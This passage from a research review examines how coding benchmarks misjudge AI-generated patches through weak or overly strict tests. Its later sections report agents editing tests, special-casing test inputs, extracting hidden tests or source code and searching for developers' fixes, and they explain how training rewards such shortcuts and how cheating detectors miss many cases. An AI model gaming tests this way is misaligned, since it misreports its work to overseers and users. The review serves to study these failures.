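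Running the tests in a better order can save much of this time. An optimised version of Opad stops at the first failure and begins with inputs that have already exposed other wrong patches. On the libtiff bug with the `&& 0` patches, it cut the time SPR needed to find the correct patch from over 100 minutes to under 10.

### Tests that fit only the reference patch

An experimenter who runs extra tests after repair avoids these problems and can take the expected results from the reference patch. But the tests may then require details that a correct patch doesn't need. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests that SWE-ABS had generated for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They revised or removed such requirements in the tests for 53 tasks before retesting the leaderboard's patches.

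One of these tasks came from pytest, a testing tool for Python. Pytest crashed when displaying certain binary values under a strict setting that forbids converting them to text automatically. The developers made the conversion explicit and limited the displayed text to 42 characters. The issue didn't ask for a particular length, and the conversion function they used allows 240 characters by default. A generated test still allowed at most 42 characters, so it would have rejected a patch that fixed the crash but kept the default.

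SWE-ABS has automatic safeguards against such tests, but the step that loosens over-specific tests can leave them too strict. For an Astropy task, the original generated test required an exact error message. The loosened version accepts other messages, but they must still contain the words "expected" and "found". A patch with a clear message such as "the first column must be 'time', not 'flux'" would fail.

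SWE-ABS also generates variants of the reference patch and loosens any test that rejects a variant judged equivalent to it. This works only if the variants differ enough from the original. For one Matplotlib task, the model described its variant as changing how the program draws grid lines, but the code differed from the reference patch only by a missing comment. Such a variant passes every test that the reference patch passes, so it can't reveal which tests are too strict.

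The 53 tasks still stood out after the revision.

| | 53 tasks with revised tests | Other 447 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the new tests reject a patch | 45 (85%) | 206 (46%) |
| Patches rejected | 501 | 1,683 |
| Patches rejected per task | 9.5 | 3.8 |

These tasks make up 11% of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejected patches. Some of the revised tests may still be too strict. The issues may also be harder to solve correctly, or so vague that agents reasonably chose a different behaviour from the developers.

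Yu, Cao and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches rejected. Their manual study of 100 rejected patches doesn't supply the latter either, because every category in it was a type of error:

| Type of error | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong data type | 7 |
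| Unhandled edge case | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

Some of the rejected patches are clearly wrong. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that creates a copy of a record. The button required permission to change records when it should have required permission to add them. One agent's patch required both, so the button stayed hidden from users who could add records but not change them. Other rejections are more debatable, such as those of the 25 patches that failed only when a database password was a number. If one rejection in ten were mistaken, the share of wrong patches that SWE-ABS found would fall from 19.8% to 17.8%. The rate of mistakes would have to be much higher to bring that share down to the 11% estimated with PatchDiff.

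### Official tests that are too strict

A benchmark's original tests can also reject good patches. According to Wu and colleagues, the developers of an agent called Agentless inspected the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and found that 10% lacked information needed to solve them, such as names or exact strings that did not appear in the issue. An agent could fix the reported problem and still fail the tests because it chose a different name.

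SWE-bench Verified should have had fewer tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, since developers had screened its tasks for this problem. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI rechecked 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models had performed inconsistently on them over repeated runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

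This percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks with overly strict tests are more likely to produce failures and so to enter the sample. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, have the fault, even if none of the other 362 do. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved. The 82 faulty tasks are not necessarily among them, but with so many faulty tests, it is hard to know how many of the remaining failures were due to the model.

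Strict tests also give an advantage to a model that has seen the reference patch in training. Such a model can reproduce a name or message that isn't in the issue, while a model that solves the problem from scratch has to guess it. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that a restrictive test can reward resemblance to an undisclosed reference patch.

SWE-bench Pro adds requirements and interface details to its task descriptions, which should reduce guessing. Its developers acknowledge that the tests can still reject valid alternatives. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. That is not the rate at which tests reject correct patches, because tasks can be broken in other ways too.

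### How the two errors cancel

False acceptances raise a benchmark score and false rejections lower it, so the score can be close to the true value even when the tests misclassify many patches. Suppose a tool submits one patch for each of 100 tasks, and 60 of the patches are correct. The table compares two invented test suites on these patches.

| | Original tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
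| Correct patches accepted | 54 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Wrong patches accepted | 10 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Reported score | 64% | 50% |
| Difference from the true 60% | +4 points | −10 points |
| Patches misjudged | 16 | 14 |
| Overfitting share | 16% | 4% |

The original tests make 16 mistakes, but the 6 false rejections offset 6 of the 10 false acceptances, so the score is only 4 points too high. The stronger tests make fewer mistakes, but nearly all of them are false rejections, so the score is 10 points too low. The stronger tests are still better for a developer deciding whether to trust a passing patch, because only 4% of the patches they accept are wrong.

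Score inflation, as defined earlier, counts only false acceptances. It falls from 10 points to 2 in this example, even though the reported score moves further from the true score. To correct a score, an auditor has to measure both false acceptances and false rejections. These errors may also offset each other to different degrees for different tools. If one tool's patches tend to resemble the developers' own, strict tests will reject fewer of its correct patches, and it may rank above a tool that solved more tasks.

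Some studies measure both how often tests accept bad patches and how often they reject good ones. SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce reported bugs, includes an experiment in which generated tests filter patches. Wu and colleagues report that 47.8% of the patches that passed the filter also passed the benchmark's official tests, but that the filter rejected 80% of the patches that could pass them.

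*SWEPatchTest* applies a stricter standard, failing any test suite that misclassifies even one patch. The best generated suites rejected the faulty code and accepted the reference patch for 59% of tasks, but they classified every patch correctly for only 9%. About five in six of the suites that passed the first check therefore misclassified at least one other patch.

The figure is low partly because a suite may have to classify many patches. The benchmark contains 82,579 patches besides the reference patches, an average of 133 per task. A suite that classified each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 133 right only 26% of the time. Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because one overly strict requirement can reject many correct patches and one missing test can let through many wrong ones.

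## What do language-model agents do with tests they can see?

When an agent revises a patch until it passes a visible test, the patch often still doesn't fix the bug. In one experiment, 27 of the 44 patches that two models revised this way failed held-out tests. Such a patch may contain only an ordinary mistake that the visible test misses. But agents also edit tests, write code that works only for the tested input, or look for the answer outside the program. GPT-5 passed the tests more than half the time on repair tasks designed so that no correct patch could pass them.

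### Revising a patch against a generated test

An open issue rarely comes with a test that reproduces it, so many agents write one from the issue text. They use it to choose between patches or to revise a patch that fails. The generated test may cover only part of the problem. If a visitor complains that the museum undercharged a fifteen-year-old, an agent might test only age 15, and that test would expose neither of the bad museum patches.

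*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this goes wrong, using a patch and a generated test for each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The paper is a revised version of *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* The patches came from Agentless, which has a model locate the fault, write patches and check them in a fixed sequence. The tests came from a separate tool that used the same model.

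If the patch failed its test, the model had up to 15 rounds of revision. In each round, it decided whether the patch or the test was at fault and rewrote that one. It stopped early if the test failed on the old code and passed on the new. Ahmed and colleagues then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on the final patch.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patch passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
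| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patch passed only after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| All patches that passed the generated test | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

The revision loop ran only on tasks where the first patch had failed, and these were probably harder, so the high failure rate after revision doesn't mean that the loop ruined good patches. At least 12 of Claude's 14 wrong patches had also been wrong before revision. Before revision, the failed generated test would have warned a developer about these patches, but the revised versions passed the test and were still wrong.

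Revision produced a small net gain of five solved tasks. Eight of Claude's revised patches passed the hidden tests, but one had already passed before revision, and revision broke two others that had passed.

One of the wrong patches was for the part of Django that displays stored JSON data. Its first version failed the generated test. The revised version passed that test but failed other cases in the hidden test.

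Low test coverage of the changed lines can be a sign of overfitting. The generated test ran every changed line for the median patch that passed both sets of tests, but less than 80% of them for the median overfitting patch. The averages were much closer, at 95% and 90%, so low coverage is a reason to check a patch again but not proof that it is wrong.

### Hiding the test from the model

An obvious remedy is to hide the test from the model. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the revision loop this way. They first kept hints about the likely faulty line and related code, then removed those too, so the model learned only whether its patch had passed.

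| What the model saw | Claude: newly passing patches | Of these, wrong | GPT-4o: newly passing patches | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and hints | 22 | 14 (64%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Hints only | 18 | 13 (72%) | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 8 (57%) | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Hiding the test reduced the number of wrong patches that passed, but it also reduced the number of correct ones. More than half of the passing patches were wrong in every version. Each row has too few patches for differences in that share to mean much. The last row does support the rule that a test no longer counts as held out once a tool uses its result.

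Ahmed and colleagues also gave the loop the benchmark's own tests for the issue. Of the patches that passed these tests, 13 of 223 (5.8%) from Claude and 22 of 194 (11.3%) from GPT-4o broke existing behaviour. Better tests probably explain part of the improvement. But because the loop could see the issue's tests, only the existing tests could expose a wrong patch, so these shares probably understate how many patches were wrong.

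### Tests that never reproduced the bug

A generated test can't show that a patch fixes a bug unless it fails on the faulty program. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) followed agents' recorded steps on SWE-bench Verified and found that the tests generated by Agentless and SWE-agent triggered the reported bug in only 41% to 57% of cases. Ahmed and colleagues' loop screened out tests that didn't fail on the faulty program, but an agent without that check may treat a passing test as confirmation of its fix.

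Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 30 tests for each of 50 tasks. Telling it where the bug was slightly increased the number of tests that reproduced the bug, from 614 to 697 out of 1,500.

Ceka and colleagues also counted patches that passed the agent's own test but failed the benchmark's. The rate was 17–26% for SWE-agent, in which the model chooses each step, and 4–5% for Agentless. They attribute the difference to Agentless's fixed workflow, which always includes a step for reproducing the issue.

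That may be part of the reason, but these rates divide by all the tasks with a patch, while an overfitting share divides by only the patches that passed. Agentless's patches tended to pass their own tests less often, which lowers its rate even if the patches that pass are no more reliable. Suppose each system patches 100 tasks. If 50 of SWE-agent's patches pass their own tests and 20 of those are wrong, its rate is 20% and its overfitting share is 40%. If 12 of Agentless's patches pass and 5 of those are wrong, its rate is 5% and its overfitting share is 42%.

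Agents can also see the project's existing tests, but they don't always run the relevant ones. AutoCodeRover, which runs the whole suite by default, always ran tests from the files that the benchmark uses to check existing behaviour. Agentless did so in 45% of cases and another agent, MASAI, in 4%. An agent that doesn't run a visible test can therefore submit a patch that breaks the behaviour the test covers.

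Agents solved fewer tasks with two to five fail-to-pass tests than tasks with at most one, even though the two groups were about equally difficult. Ceka and colleagues describe this as agents overfitting to the tests they are given, but agents on SWE-bench don't see the fail-to-pass tests. A simpler explanation is that several tests catch more wrong patches than one does, and may also reject more correct ones.

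### When the agent targets the test

These counts don't distinguish a careless fix from one designed around the test, but records of the agent's actions and written reasoning sometimes do. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies the behaviours that appear in such records. These behaviours include changing the tests or their expected outputs, tampering with the program that runs them, writing code specialised to the visible tests, and reasoning about the hidden tests or the scoring procedure when deciding what to submit.

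In one example, from the PHP date library Carbon, the agent added a branch to the program because a visible test used a particular configuration. The paper says only that the patch may overfit. Programmers also add branches after reading a failing test, and such a branch is correct if the program should treat that case differently.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to count cases of deliberate special-casing in ordinary tasks. However, narrow rules for the failing test were uncommon among the wrong Defects4J patches that Cai and colleagues examined.

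### Tasks that no correct patch can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed the ambiguity by making the tests contradict the task, so that any program that passes them must violate its description. They made two versions of each task. In the one-off version, one expected result is wrong. For the museum function, a test might require a price of 7 at age 30, although the stated price is 10. In the conflicting version, the suite requires both 10 and 7 at age 30.

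ImpossibleBench used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests for repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and short programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For the repair tasks, it kept an altered test file only if both the unpatched program and the reference patch failed it, which left 349 tasks. The other 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench.

Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. In the main experiment, the instructions told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests or adapt their code to pass them. An agent that passed had therefore also broken the instructions.

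With these strict instructions, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Rates were much lower on the short problems, where agents had no tools by default, and GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

Zhong and colleagues found four methods among the passes on conflicting repair tasks:

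- editing the tests
- making comparisons succeed whatever the value
- returning different results on repeated calls with the same input
- recognising the test and returning what it expects

GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of their passes. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing. These counts come from Claude Opus 4's classification of the records.

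The experiment measures what agents do when the correct approach cannot pass the tests. In ordinary repair, an agent can pass by fixing the bug, so these rates don't apply. GPT-5's rate of 54% here doesn't mean that 54% of its passing patches on normal tasks special-case the tests.

Some of the altered tests were also defective. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which later used the benchmark in an experiment, left out 54 of 348 one-off repair tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file. Some of these files no longer compiled. An agent that repaired such a file and passed would count as cheating, and one that left it alone could not pass. The defects could therefore have raised or lowered the published rates.

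The benchmark also combines two faults, editing tests and special-casing. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) separates them in a smaller set of 20 Python tasks by restoring the original tests after the agent finishes. If the program still passes a test that contradicts the task, the code must contain a special case. For example, one task asks for a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation, but one of its tests requires the checker to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

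### Do stronger models do it more?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best model they tested, had the highest cheating rates they highlight, while the older GPT-4.1 rarely cheated. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The rate also depends on skill, because it counts only successful shortcuts and some of these are hard to program. A weak model might try to get round the tests as often as a strong one but fail. In support of this, Zhong and colleagues found that agents passed the impossible version of a task more often when the original was easy. One suggested reason is that an agent needs to understand the code to find a shortcut.

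*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 30 solvable tasks, each of which is to build a program from a written specification. The programs range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows in separate queries, while a held-out test does both in one query. The measure is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

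All the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps. The gaps also grew with program size. The gap at the 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not remove the gap and sometimes widened it.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. That label is too broad, because an ordinary design error can make a program that handles two features separately fail when they are combined. One agent clearly did hack its reward, though, by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a table and looked up the answers.

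The results of *SpecBench* and *ImpossibleBench* are compatible. A stronger model is more likely to build a working program, which narrows the gap on solvable tasks. When no working program can pass the test, the same skill makes it easier to get around it.

### Instructions, access and a way to stop

In *ImpossibleBench*, agents' behaviour on impossible tasks depended heavily on the conditions. The table gives the proportion of conflicting tasks that agents passed before and after each change in conditions.

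| Change | Model and type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest instructions replaced by strictest | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Loosest instructions replaced by strictest | o3, short problems | over 85% | 33% |
| Looser instructions replaced by strict ones | GPT-5, repair | 66% | 54% |
| Looser instructions replaced by strict ones | Claude Opus 4.1, repair | 55% | 50% |
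| Option to stop and request human help | GPT-5, repair | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and request human help | o3, repair | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | average of all models, repair | 38% | 33% |

The loosest instructions were to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but the agent could not do both. Some of the 92% therefore reflects a contradictory request. The strictest instructions covered how to handle the contradiction, and GPT-5 almost always followed them on short problems.

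Instructions made much less difference on repair tasks. The option to stop was far more effective there for OpenAI's models, probably because the agent no longer had to keep submitting after each failure, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Extra submissions helped with legitimate work too, raising the average pass rate on the original repair tasks from 80% to 83%.

Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on the impossible tasks almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and restored most of the performance on the original tasks. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited tests, but agents could still special-case the tests. Patches can also contain ordinary mistakes that a test misses, whether or not it is hidden, so the low pass rate on impossible tasks does not measure the share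 of patches that overfit.

### Searching for the answer elsewhere

Agents that cannot see the tests may look for the developers' fix instead. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, including Linux. The models had no internet access, and Gui had removed the later versions of each project that might contain the fix. Nearly every model still searched for the fix in the project's stored history or elsewhere on the machine.

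These attempts clustered on the hardest tasks and usually began after a legitimate effort had stalled. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, agents cheated more on easy tasks. The results probably differ because Gui counted attempts, whereas Zhong and colleagues counted successes. Some of what Gui counted could also be normal work. For example, listing the installed software falls into the most serious category, but a programmer might do that to check which libraries are available.

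Internet access makes it easier for agents to find existing solutions. In one experiment in *ProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuilt existing programs with internet access and explicit instructions not to cheat. For each of the three stronger models, a majority of nine model-based judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for cheating, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. Unlike an overfitting patch, a copied program may be entirely correct, but copying still inflates the score because it is no longer evidence that the agent could write the program itself.

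### One model, three scores

Such behaviour can make a capability test almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

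METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

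| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these three ways of scoring the runs as a robust measurement. Counting a run as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task legitimately without the shortcut. Excluding the runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and a benchmark that checks only the final test result does this by default.

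METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post because METR had received confidential information, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. According to the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI also reports "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the system card, its safety report on the model.

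### What training on test results rewards

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. For repair tasks, the score usually comes from running tests. If a patch passes by special-casing the test inputs, training reinforces it just as it would a correct fix.

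A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a bug and earns 1 point for each one that passes the test. One attempt fixes the bug, two special-case the test and five fail. The average is 3/8, so all three passing attempts score 5/8 above average and become more likely. Training reinforces each special case as much as the correct fix, and there are twice as many special cases.

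On a harder bug, the model might produce no correct fix. If two special cases pass and six attempts fail, the average drops to 2/8 and each special case scores 6/8 above it. Training then rewards only the shortcut, and by a larger margin. (The full method also rescales these differences, which doesn't alter the result here.)

Scoring the same programs with two checkers can reveal whether a model is learning to exploit loopholes in its tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains four small models on competitive programming problems, using a checker with loopholes to assign the reward. A strict checker that plays no part in training then audits the programs. If the pass rate rises faster on the checker with loopholes than on the strict one, the model is learning to exploit the loopholes.

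Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on coding tasks led a model to disable tests instead of improving the code. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models trained on simple tasks with loopholes went on to exploit different loopholes in more complex tasks. Removing a loophole from one task may therefore not be enough if the model has learned from other tasks to exploit loopholes more generally.

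Gui argues that models search for the developers' fix because similar searches succeeded during training. All nine models used the same tools and instructions, so the differences between them must come from the models. But Gui could not observe the models' training, so the explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, training tasks should not contain the fix. Blocking access to the fix after training kept the models from finding it, but they still searched for it.

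The lower rates for newer Claude models suggest that developers can reduce the behaviour, although *ImpossibleBench* doesn't establish what changed between versions. A lower detected rate could also mean that the behaviour has become harder to detect. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to look for cheating in the records of passing runs. The models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on repair tasks. In one case the models missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had justified matching a wrong test as a way to keep the program compatible with older versions.

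METR raises the same concern about future models but finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. It credits OpenAI with not penalising the model's written reasoning during training, since such penalties could teach a model to hide shortcuts while still taking them.

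## Under the same tests and the same judge, do stronger agents overfit less?

On the same benchmark with the same judge, stronger agents tend to have a slightly smaller share of wrong patches among those that pass the tests. Changing the model made little difference to that share over most of the range, because a larger proportion of a stronger model's wrong patches pass the tests. Putting the same model into a better agent reduced the share more.

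The counts for successive generations of tools cannot show whether stronger agents overfit less, because the bugs, the judges and the help that tools received also changed. Two audits of SWE-bench Verified and a review by software maintainers avoid most of these problems.

### Thirty leading agents

The SWE-ABS audit ran one set of strengthened tests on the passing patches of 30 agents. Yu, Cao and colleagues list each agent's score before and after, which gives the share of its passing patches that the new tests rejected:

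rejected share = fall in score / original score

The share is 21.1% (16.6/78.8) for the top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, and 15.5%, 20.3% and 16.9% for the next three. The table groups all 30 agents by their original rank.

| Rank | Original scores | Average fall | Rejected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 74.6–78.8% | 14.1 points | 18.5% |
| 11–20 | 71.8–74.6% | 14.6 points | 19.8% |
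| 21–30 | 70.4–71.8% | 15.0 points | 21.2% |

The share tends to fall slightly as scores rise, but the correlation across the 30 agents is weak (−0.29), and chance alone would produce one at least that strong more than one time in ten. Agents with similar scores can also have quite different shares. The Sonar Foundation Agent scored 75.0% and has the lowest share, 14.4%, while TRAE's June 2025 version scored 75.2% and has a share of 22.9%.

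These agents are all within 8.4 points of each other, which is too narrow a range to reveal much. A typical agent has about 370 passing patches, so chance could shift its share by about four points in either direction.

The PatchDiff study compared three earlier tools whose scores are slightly further apart. The table gives the share of each tool's passing patches that Wang and colleagues found to behave differently from the reference patch.

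| Tool | Score | Passing patches that behaved differently |
|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 29.3% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 32.2% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 27.2% |

The weakest tool has the lowest share here, as it did for patches that broke existing tests, but the differences are small and could be due to chance. Many of these patches may be correct. If the proportion of errors Wang and colleagues found in their sample applies equally to all three tools, 10% to 12% of each tool's passing patches were wrong.

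### Twenty-nine models in one set-up

A second set of results from Yu, Cao and colleagues covers a much wider range of strength, with original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%. It compares 29 model configurations in a bash-only set-up, where the model works entirely through a command line.

| Rank | Average score | Score with SWE-ABS tests | Fall | Rejected share | Share of wrong patches that had passed |
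|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 68.9% | 51.9% | 17.0 points | 24.7% | 35% |
| 11–20 | 57.6% | 42.2% | 15.4 points | 26.8% | 27% |
| 21–29 | 18.9% | 13.7% | 5.2 points | 27.5% | 6% |

The average score more than tripled from the bottom group to the top, but the rejected share fell by less than three points. Score inflation also more than tripled, from 5.2 points to 17.0.

The last column helps explain why. It shows an estimate of *f*, the chance that a wrong patch passes the original tests. The estimate assumes that the new tests' results are correct and counts every task without a correct patch as a wrong patch. The top group solved nearly four times as many tasks as the bottom group, which on its own would have sharply cut the overfitting share. But the top group's wrong patches passed the original tests about six times as often, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Iyengar found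 the same rise in *f* on the short programs of HumanEval.

The share may fall faster among the best models. It was 22% for the four configurations that scored above 70% (using Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 27% for the other 25. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low score of 10.2% is doubtful, because the model passed more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in a sample that METR used. The group's figures still hold if the row has the wrong label, since the score and the fall come from the same patches, but they are less reliable if the run itself was faulty.

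### The same model in different agents

Five of these models also appear among the 30 leading agents, inside more elaborate software. For each one, the table compares the bash-only set-up with the highest-scoring agent listed as using that model, which holds both the model and the tests constant.

| Model | Bash-only score | Rejected share | Best other agent | Score | Rejected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
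| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.8% | 29.3% | EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 16.9% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 25.1% | Tools | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 25.2% | Prometheus | 74.4% | 21.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 22.9% | Sonar | 75.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 23.5% | live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 15.5% |

In all five cases, the judge rejected a smaller share of the better agent's passing patches. The better agent also produced fewer wrong patches that passed the tests, so score inflation fell while the score rose. With Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, inflation fell from 19 points to 13.

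Extra reasoning had a similar effect. Setting GPT-5.2's reasoning to high raised its bash-only score from 69.0% to 71.8% and reduced the rejected share from 25% to 21%.

The better agents may run more of the project's tests, or compare several patches before submitting one. Either could remove wrong patches that a single attempt would leave in place. But the comparison doesn't identify the cause, and it includes only agents in the top 30.

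Improving an agent doesn't always lower its rejected share. Warp's score rose from 71.0% to 75.8% between its June and September 2025 versions, and its rejected share fell from 25.9% to 17.7%. Refact.ai's agent and Prometheus also raised their scores by at least three points between versions, but their rejected shares changed by less than one point.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, can notice faults that no test checks for, and they care about more than correct behaviour. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed patches as they would in their own projects. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on pytest.

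The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them and failed 31. METR included the failing patches to check whether the tests had rejected valid ones, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the 27 tasks these patches covered. METR therefore assumed that maintainers would reject every failing patch.

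METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub but could not run the projects' automatic checks. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests.

METR mixed the AI patches with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. To account for this, METR divides each merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its tasks merged gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

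On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the maintainers merged just under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

METR also estimated each model's 50% time horizon from both sets of verdicts.

| Model | Patches that passed, of 95 tasks | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
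|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The time horizons are unstable because SWE-bench has a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate. METR considers the large difference between the two columns reliable, but not the trend within either.

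METR plots each model's merge rate among passing patches but doesn't give the numbers. According to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model.

METR reported an average gap of 20.6 points for the four Claude models and 24.2 points for all five models including GPT-5, which implies a gap of roughly 39 points for GPT-5. This estimate implies that maintainers merged a little under 30% of GPT-5's passing patches, compared with slightly over 40% for the Claude models. GPT-5 passed twice as many tasks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a high pass rate did not guarantee a high merge rate.

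### Functional faults and poor code

Maintainers may refuse a patch for reasons other than overfitting. METR asked them for their main reason, and only two of the categories concern wrong behaviour: the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs, or it breaks other code. A patch that works but is wordy or ignores the project's conventions is correct in the sense used here. Maintainers also refused 32% of the human patches, all of which had passed the tests and been merged, which suggests that such objections are common.

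The share of refusals due to functional faults is uncertain. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, basic functional errors made up "a meaningful chunk". LeadDev quotes Simon Ritter of the software company Azul, who noted that maintainers rarely cited damage to other code as the reason. So the study supports an overfitting share below 60% but doesn't give the exact figure.

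METR's account of successive models suggests that functional faults did not decline steadily:

- From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, the maintainers merged many more patches, but they also found more passing patches with functional faults.
- From 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the merge rate barely rose. Many tasks moved from failing the tests to passing with only poor code quality.
- From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality.

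GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models, which could account for its low merge rate without any extra overfitting.

The step from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 shows why a lower merge rate doesn't necessarily mean more overfitting. Suppose one model has 51 passing patches, of which maintainers merge 22 and refuse 12 for functional faults and 17 for poor quality. A stronger model has 60 passing patches, of which maintainers again merge 22 and refuse 12 for functional faults, but refuse 26 for poor quality. The merge rate among passing patches falls from 43% to 37%, but the share that overfit, meaning those refused for functional faults, also falls, from 24% to 20%.

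Results by project also suggest that maintainers and tests measure different things.

| Project | METR's adjusted gap | Tasks where SWE-ABS exposed a wrong patch |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 points | 28% |
| Sphinx | 23.3 points | 80% |
| pytest | 43.1 points | 47% |

Pytest has the largest gap, even though Sphinx's tests appear to be the weakest. If overfitting caused most refusals, Sphinx's gap should be the largest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the pytest gap may partly reflect that maintainer's standards.

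### A widening gap with a constant share

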